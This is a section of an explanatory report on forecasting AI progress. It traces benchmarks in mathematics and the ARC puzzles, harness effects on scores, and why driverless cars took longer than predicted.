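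In OpenAI's tests on the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not reason at length, solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a second model to pick the best of 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. OpenAI also reported that o1's scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason, so developers could now scale both of these as well as model size and training text. On a sample of 500 problems from MATH, o1 scored 94.8%, whereas scores on that benchmark had started at 7% three and a half years earlier.

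### Proofs that a computer can check

A model can reach the correct final answer through bad reasoning, as Hendrycks and colleagues had already seen. Most research problems also ask for a proof, which can't be checked against an answer key. Proof assistants such as Lean address both difficulties. In Lean, a mathematician writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

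A proof checker such as Lean can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, since it either accepts or rejects each proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way from tens of millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems for AlphaProof, and it took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have nine hours in all. For the hardest problems, it generated variations and trained on those before returning to the original, which makes training and test-time compute hard to separate. A checker also makes rare successes useful, because it can pick out one valid proof among thousands of failures.

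### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limits. A year later, GPT-5.6 Pro solved all six problems on the first attempt, according to MBI Deep Dives' *From an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance*.

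Many mathematicians thought that research was different from competition problems. After the 2025 results, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." In the same comment, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on a problem, while researchers spend months or years. He expected the obstacles to include long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. In a later interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, he predicted that in the next ten years AI would not autonomously solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. He gave about a 15% chance that one of the known approaches to the Riemann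 hypothesis would succeed in that time.

The first open problems that AI systems solved, in early 2026, were minor. Some had attracted little attention, and some had solutions much like ones already in print. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which it grows as *n* raised to a fixed power greater than one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for mathematics. Kucharski's *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence* quotes Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, as saying he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

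Progress then became very fast. In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. It estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten would cost about $2,000, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. By early October, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, was reporting a "deluge" of 377 proofs from the company.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, they are

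∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure divided by the density, *ν* the viscosity and *f* any outside force. The viscosity term smooths the motion out, while the second term can concentrate it. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Its official wording has four versions, and settling any one of them solves the problem. Versions A and B state that an unforced flow always stays smooth, and versions C and D that a smoothly forced one can break down.

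OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of statements C and D in the official problem description, which say that smooth solutions can fail to exist for some fluids driven by a smooth external force. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up, while its total energy stays finite. The proof leaves open whether the same breakdown can happen without an external force.

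OpenAI started on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had settled two of the Millennium problems. It ran groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents were copies of an unreleased model and could execute code and exchange messages. One of the easier problems was the Navier–Stokes question for a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can break down. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes itself the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them this solution. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, used software to collect each group's best ideas, and passed these to other groups.

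A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such guidance produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They had written about 130 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million novels. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model weaker than the one behind the agents, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

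People therefore chose the problem, directed the effort and paid for a great deal of computation, while the agents found the argument. Earlier human work may also have helped indirectly. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, and had made a breakthrough in mid-August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes the dispute over credit that followed. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

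### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate is never much larger than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

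Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after a closer collaboration with AI than in the Navier–Stokes work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by his account, he directed the search, starting with an easier version of the mathematics and then moving to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Anthropic's model Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

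Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers and confirmed it the next day. There is no version that people can read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they do not yet understand why.

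### The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions

Two weeks later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture stated that any space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere, which is the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space, is also smoothly the same. Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches up their points, and smoothly the same if such a map and its inverse can also be differentiated any number of times. One counterexample, known as an exotic sphere, is enough to refute the conjecture.

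To show that a space is exotic, mathematicians have to rule out every possible smooth map. They do this with an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that are smoothly the same. The work has two arguments, which use different invariants. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof uses one of them to establish that an exotic sphere exists. OpenAI's six papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

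The other argument follows a programme that people began. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognised that the argument uses "lasagna modules", invariants that Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined and published in 2022. The model found a use for these invariants that their inventors had not managed to find, but it did not have to invent them.

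### Questions and theories

Sceptics now point to mathematical work other than proof. In August 2026, shortly before the Navier–Stokes result, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that mathematicians do at least two things that AI systems have not been shown to do: ask the right questions and open new fields. Machines have taken over parts of mathematics before. Great mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, and nobody regrets that computers now do it. Ord expects the automation of proof to be another such step, with deeper work still to be done.

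His argument about questions starts from how many are possible. If a mathematical statement is 80 characters long and each character is one of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁶ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. A machine that spent only a microsecond on each would never reach the ones that matter. Being able to judge how interesting a question is would not help, because there isn't time to judge them all. Mathematicians somehow go almost directly to good questions without generating the bad ones.

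Ord also measures the value of a question in bits. A yes-or-no question and its answer together make a theorem, and the answer supplies only one bit, so the question contains nearly all the information. However, the number of bits is a weak guide to effort, since the missing bit in the Riemann hypothesis took 167 years to find.

Ord's argument about training is the most relevant to forecasting. Nobody has a good benchmark for asking the right questions, so developers also lack good training data and a verifiable reward for it. He sees little reason why models should have this skill unless they picked it up as a by-product of reading mathematics or learning to prove things.

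New fields are rarer still. Probability theory, the geometry of curved and higher-dimensional spaces, and the theory of computation all gave mathematicians the concepts to ask questions that nobody could have stated before. Ord thinks the key ideas of the new geometries could have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. He says there is little evidence either way on whether AI will create new fields, though it may learn to do so very quickly.

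The mathematician Bessis makes a similar point in *The fall of the theorem economy*, writing that his reputation rests on a classical problem he solved, but that the better mathematics was the definition that made the solution possible. In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how it can take a century to learn whether a new concept was a breakthrough. Reinforcement learning worked on proofs because Lean can check a proof within hours or days and so provide a reward, but there is no comparably fast reward for new concepts.

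Patel replied to Ord in November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), accepting Ord's description of mathematics but disputing its practical importance. He agrees that AI has done best where results are easy to check, as with counterexamples, and that new concepts matter more to mathematics than most individual theorems. But he argues that, because AI systems solved a Millennium problem "all without the ability to ask powerful questions", lacking that ability is a smaller limit on what they can achieve than it sounds. He then applies the point to AI research, where he thinks progress depends less on new theory.

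The Riemann proof came a week after Patel's essay and weakens the idea that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples, since it shows that a general statement is true. Proofs on this scale also cast some doubt on Ord's division. Anyone who proves a hard theorem must choose intermediate statements to aim for, and most choices are useless. A system that does this well can already find good questions when the goal is fixed. Choosing the goal is still a different task, and in all three famous cases people had chosen it decades or centuries earlier.

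Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, goes further than Patel. He had previously said that he had not seen AI build theories, create new definitions or show taste in choosing questions, and in September he still thought that AI systems were arguably worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining. Yet he now assumes that systems "robustly superhuman" at most or all aspects of mathematics will arrive soon. He advises mathematicians not to retreat to the skills at which people still do better than AI, because universities change much more slowly than the models.

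### Method and timing

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that larger versions of the models of 2021 would not solve MATH, and PaLM's 8.8% is the best evidence for this. They were only partly right that solving it would take "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs". Minerva reached 50% with the same kind of network by training on more mathematical text, writing out its working, and taking a majority vote among sampled answers. They had already tested extra mathematical text and written working, and the written working mainly needed a larger model before it began to help. Reinforcement learning on checked answers is closer to the new method they called for. It raised scores from the middle of the range to the top and made research-level proofs possible, though it also depended on large models that sometimes succeeded before this training began.

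They did not say how long the wait would be, but others did and overestimated it. The forecasters knew about the slow trend and allowed for faster progress, yet their forecast of 52% in 2025 was about three years too late. Litt made a larger error of the same kind about the Millennium problems, even though several of the obstacles he listed were real. In both cases, people identified what was missing but assumed it would take a long time to arrive.

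The precedent applies less well to Ord's barrier. MATH came with an answer key, and Lean provides something like one for any statement that mathematicians can formalise, so developers could use success on those tasks as a training signal once models succeeded occasionally. To do the same for theory-building, they would need a quick substitute for the judgement that mathematicians reach over decades. Litt suggested to Epoch AI that people would try to build a test of taste of this kind. If a model can learn to predict which ideas mathematicians will later find fruitful, AI systems could overcome this barrier as quickly as they did the others. If only long use can reveal a theory's value, the barrier could last much longer, even while AI systems continue to prove whatever people ask them to.

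## The ARC puzzles

AI systems learned to solve hard mathematics problems partly because computers can check the answers, which let developers train models on millions of problems. In 2019, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had argued that skill gained this way is not intelligence, and he published a set of puzzles designed so that practice would help very little. For almost five years, language models did badly on them while improving at nearly everything else. Many sceptics came to see the puzzles as the clearest example of a barrier that scale would not remove.

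### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet separates intelligence from skill. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by collecting enough training data or writing enough rules, and the resulting system may be useless at everything else. He defines intelligence instead as "skill-acquisition efficiency", the rate at which a system turns what it already has into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

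intelligence = average over tasks of *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

where *P* is the knowledge the system starts with (its priors), *E* is the experience it gets of the task, and *GD* is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the situations it must handle differ from those it has practised on. A task counts only if the system reaches a set level of skill at it. If one system needs three examples to get there and another needs 300,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent. Chollet measures all three quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a certain job. Nobody can compute that in general, so the formula is a guide to designing tests and cannot produce a score itself.

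His test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 puzzles of which he kept 200 hidden. Each puzzle usually has about three pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grids contain green lines on a black background. Some lines form closed loops and others have gaps. The second grids are identical except that the black squares inside the closed loops are yellow. Most people see at once that the rule is to fill in whatever the green lines enclose.

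Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another. The rules use only what Chollet, following developmental psychologists, calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together, counting, and simple geometry. Knowing a language or many facts therefore gives no advantage. Guessing is hopeless too, because a ten-by-ten grid with ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

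An answer counts only if every square is right. As with long sums, this could hide partial progress. A model that gets 99% of squares right, with independent errors, would get only 37% of ten-by-ten grids entirely right.

### From GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, according to Chollet. A program with no machine learning won that year's competition with about 20%, by trying combinations of handwritten grid operations and keeping those that fitted the examples. Four years later GPT-4o scored 5%, although outside estimates put the training compute of its predecessor, GPT-4, at about 70 times GPT-3's. The best ordinary language model of mid-2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 14%.

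In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started ARC Prize, a competition and later a foundation, to test whether general intelligence needs new ideas. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% in six months. Many of the strongest entries used test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, the system rotates and recolours the puzzle's examples to make many more, then briefly trains a small model on them.

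Other entrants used large commercial models and about 1,000 times the computing budget, and did roughly as well. One of them, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method scored 43%, whereas GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then outscored all other systems. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that an early version had scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. The first run cost about $20 a puzzle at the prices then assumed, which implies several thousand dollars a puzzle for the second. ARC Prize later raised its estimate for the first run to $200 a puzzle. Paying a person to solve one would have cost about $5.

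| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| Competition winner, program search | 2020 | about 20% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | mid-2024 | 5% |
| GPT-4o, writing thousands of programs | mid-2024 | 43% |
| o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model | September 2024 | 18% |
| Best competition system | November 2024 | 55.5% |
| o3, early version | December 2024 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
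| GPT-4.5, very large, no long reasoning | February 2025 | 10% |

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced it. In his view, earlier models stored a vast number of small procedures and fetched the one that best matched a question, so they failed when a question needed a new combination of procedures. He thought that o3 built such combinations while answering, by searching through possible chains of reasoning much as AlphaGo's successors search through moves. This was partly a guess, since OpenAI had not published the method. Its researchers described o3 simply as o1 with more reinforcement learning.

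GPT-4.5 is the best evidence that Chollet was right about model size. OpenAI made it much larger than GPT-4 but did not train it to reason at length, and it solved one puzzle in ten. But the rise from o1-preview's 18% to o3's 87.5% within about three months suggests that scale mattered again once reasoning models existed.

The o3 result also had two caveats. OpenAI had included three quarters of the public training puzzles in the model's training data, and the version it released to customers in April 2025 scored only 53% at its medium setting. But costs fell quickly. By December 2025, an OpenAI model was solving about 90% of the puzzles for roughly $12 each, mainly because it no longer needed hundreds of parallel attempts.

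### ARC-AGI-2 and the 2026 competition

Chollet had already said that o3 was not generally intelligent and would probably score below 30% on a harder set of puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used rules that interact or change with context. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report by Chollet and colleagues, describes tests in which people with no training solved every puzzle, though no single person had to solve them all. At launch, ordinary language models scored about zero, and no reasoning model scored above roughly 4%.

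The top score in the 2025 competition was 24%, achieved by a four-billion-parameter model that a team at the chip company NVIDIA had trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. Commercial models improved faster. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

Competition entries must run without internet access, so they cannot call commercial models, and entrants must publish their code. ARC Prize announced the year's results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed on ARC-AGI-2 to win the grand prize, which nobody had won before. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, a score also reported in *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026).

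*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 using four modest graphics processors for 12 hours. Several copies of an openly available language model each write programs that might solve a puzzle and test them on the examples, and another copy inspects and revises the results.

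The hard part was fitting the model into memory. Its 176 billion parameters would take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but the four processors have 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the model's components, stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter, and retrained the model to recover some of the lost accuracy. No single step accounted for the score, as the paper's title suggests.

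This entry is small only in the hardware it runs on. The language model had already been through a large training run that somebody else paid for. Systems that really are small have also done surprisingly well:

| System | Training | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | puzzles only | about 45% | about 8% |
| Vakde's small transformer | puzzles only, 90 minutes on one graphics card | 44% | 7% |
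| Case and Danger's AlexNot | none, no neural network | – | 13% |
| 2026 entry, 76 million parameters | from scratch | – | 36% |

The first of these won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award. Its network goes over its own answer many times, improving it a little on each pass. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a model on the known puzzles and on the examples from the test puzzles, with the answers withheld. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger searched for the shortest program that accounts for the examples, which took 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean nothing. On ARC-AGI-1, a model with seven million parameters did far better than GPT-4o, so middling scores did not require a large model. But only systems built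 on large language models have come close to full marks yet.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, drops the example pairs. It consists of hundreds of small turn-based games, and ARC Prize (2026) gives players no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of squares in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. It has to work out which shapes are objects, what the actions do and what counts as winning by acting and watching what changes. Each game has several levels, and what a player learns on one helps with the next.

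The score depends on efficiency as well as success, in keeping with Chollet's definition. ARC Prize recorded how many actions people needed when they met each game for the first time, and compares a model's count with that baseline. At launch the baseline was the second most efficient person on each level, and the formula was

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

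so a model that took three times as many actions as the baseline scored 11%. A human score of 100% therefore describes a good player, not a typical one. From the recorded games, OpenAI has estimated that the average tester would score 48%.

Every leading system scored below 1% in March, and in later tests GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later.

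Then in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another, called the Provider Adapter. (A harness is the software around a model in a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and may do.) With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

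| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning per move raised Astra's score and also made the test cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, the extra reasoning made almost no difference. Much of the reasoning with the standard harness seems to have repeated work the model had already done.

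### What two settings changed

OpenAI had noticed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on simple puzzle games, even though it could settle open questions in mathematics and finish commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol still had access to its past moves and brief notes about them, but not to the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A single grid takes 4,096 characters at one per square, so the record could hold about 40 screens at most.

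OpenAI changed two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, known as compaction, has the model summarise a long record instead of losing the start of it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. The model's parameters and training were the same, so neither scale nor a better model can explain the gain.

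Researchers outside OpenAI got much higher scores from Sol. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness. That score is somewhat inflated, because the team replayed games that had gone badly, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. They could also study those 25 games while designing the harness. Even so, one model with fixed parameters scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games, depending on the software around it.

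Forecasters can misread a low score because it may partly reflect how the model was tested. Here, part of the obstacle was that the test kept erasing the model's intermediate reasoning, which engineers fixed within weeks. In early July, before that fix, a reasonable person could have concluded that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar game and that only a new kind of system could.

A harness can also overstate a model's ability if its builders supply the ability that the test is meant to measure. In comments reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." By that rule, OpenAI's 38.3% is fair and the 95% is not. The comparison in The Decoder's headline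 is still unreliable, because Opus 5's 30.2% came from hidden games, on which Sol had also scored lower than on the public ones.

Sol with the same kind of memory as Astra reached only 38.3%, on the easier public games, so most of the distance to Astra's 99.9% has to come from Astra itself. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in using the September results to discount the 99.9%. ARC Prize also found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, in a shorthand it invented, and then planned with them. Zeng and colleagues had to build that procedure around earlier models. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

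The gap between harnesses has persisted. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open system on limited hardware. Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files they can reread. No parameters change during play, so all the learning is in the files. Whether a system can keep what it learns after the session ends is a separate problem.

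### A real barrier or a narrow test?

People disagree about what these results mean. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* says that beating the first two versions took real breakthroughs in AI capabilities. An earlier Decoder article, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, made nearly the opposite case, attributing the scores to effort aimed at the test. Its example is Poetiq, a company whose software guides a language model to write, run and repair code for each ARC puzzle. Poetiq answered that only this solver is specialised and that the system behind it is general.

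Good evidence supports the suspicion. Tiny models that can do nothing else solve close to half of ARC-AGI-1. The 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of practice puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while people need none. Chollet and his colleagues wrote in their 2025 report that reasoning models' performance still depended on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that this had created new forms of contamination. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids as bare numbers, its reasoning referred to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned them. Its training data evidently included a great deal of ARC material. Chollet's formula counts that experience in the denominator, but a percentage score leaves it out.

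Success on one version also did not carry over to the next. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. If the grid puzzles measured the ability to learn anything new, the ARC-AGI-3 score should have been much higher. The harness explains some of the difference, but Sol was still well short of a good human player even after OpenAI fixed the harness.

None of this shows that scale alone would have been enough. Sceptics had claimed specifically that larger models trained only to predict text would not solve these puzzles. GPT-4.5's results supported this claim, and reasoning models solved the puzzles by a different method. So the barrier was real, and it lasted about five years. But the puzzles did not isolate intelligence in Chollet's sense, because a system could pass by having seen enough similar puzzles, and developers had good reason to train their systems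 on them.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to attribute to practice. The scored games are hidden, each has its own rules, and general-purpose models from three companies now score above 97% in ARC Prize's table. But developers publish little about their training data, and they may well have built thousands of similar games to train on. Size seems to matter too. In the same table, Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scores 2.8%, the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4%, and the large Fable 5.2 scores 97.7%. However, ARC Prize doesn't name the harness used for these scores, and Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes.

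### Chollet's position now

Chollet has changed his forecast for general intelligence more than his definition of it. In 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time to general intelligence from about ten years to about five because reasoning models, unlike earlier ones, could adapt to new problems. He does not regard a high ARC score as proof of general intelligence. ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between current AI and a system that could learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

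Models are solving such tasks sooner than they used to. It took five years for a model to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 lasted 15 months at most, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months, if one allows a harness that preserves reasoning. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of known ones. This is close to the ability that Ord thinks AI systems lack in mathematics, and it will be just as hard to score automatically.

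## Driverless cars

While each new set of ARC puzzles lasted less time than the one before, driverless cars improved very quickly at first, then took far longer to become a public service than most of their developers had forecast. In 2005, five vehicles drove themselves across 132 miles of desert. Another 15 years passed before the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel, and in late 2026 the leading American service still covers only parts of some cities.

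### Early success and the forecasts that followed

On 13 March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles set off from Barstow, California, on a 142-mile desert course. According to DARPA (2014), the US military research agency that ran the race, none finished and the best travelled 7.5 miles. The agency held a second race 19 months later over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and the fastest, Stanford University's Stanley, took 6 hours and 53 minutes. All but one of the 23 finalists went further than any vehicle had in 2004. In 2007, six of 11 teams completed a course in a staged city, where their vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other moving cars.

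Google started its own project in 2009 and hired several veterans of these races. By the company's count, its cars had driven more than 300,000 miles without an accident by September 2012. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that month that driverless cars would be commercially available within a decade (Chea, 2012, *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill*). At the same event, he said you could "count on one hand the number of years" until the public would get to try the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012).

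Carmakers made similar promises. Ford (2016) announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in high-volume commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. Two years later Waymo, formerly Google's project, agreed to buy electric cars from Jaguar. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) planned to build up to 20,000 of them in the first two years of production, enough for a potential one million trips a day. Fortune (2018) reported that the cars would join Waymo's fleet from 2020.

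Waymo opened the first public service without safety drivers in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix suburbs. Brin's ten-year forecast came true, but only for people in one small area, and his five-year forecast was about three years too early. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without launching the car. The least accurate forecast was a million trips a day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports state figures of about 51,000 driverless Waymo trips a day in California in September 2026. Even if Waymo provided as many trips in its other states combined, the total would be about a tenth of the forecast.

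### Why rare events caused the delay

A driverless car must keep to its lane, stop at red lights and give way on almost every trip, so engineers find most faults in these skills early and can fix them. Serious accidents come from rare situations. Americans drive about 92 million miles for every road death and 1.3 million for every reported injury. Completing a 132-mile course shows that a vehicle can drive, but the course is far too short to measure how often it would hurt someone.

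Google's 300,000 crash-free miles in 2012 were also weak evidence. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so an average driver would have a 57% chance of covering the same distance without one. Test driving was a slow way to find rare hazards. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles on their own between 2009 and 2015, so a situation that arises once in 10 million miles had only a 12% chance of turning up.

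One such situation ended the robotaxi programme of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

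Rare failures also take a great deal of driving to measure. Two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, worked out how much in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, begin with the simplest case, a fleet that has no failures at all. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is no higher than *F*, a company must drive so far that a fleet with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of avoiding a death:

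(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F*

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *F*, the death rate per mile, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and *n*, the distance the cars must drive without a death to demonstrate that rate, is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Because *n* is proportional to 1/*F*, demonstrating a rate ten times lower would take 2.75 billion miles. One death during the test raises the 275-million-mile requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million.

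Kalra and Paddock also consider stricter tests, and apply all of them to injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
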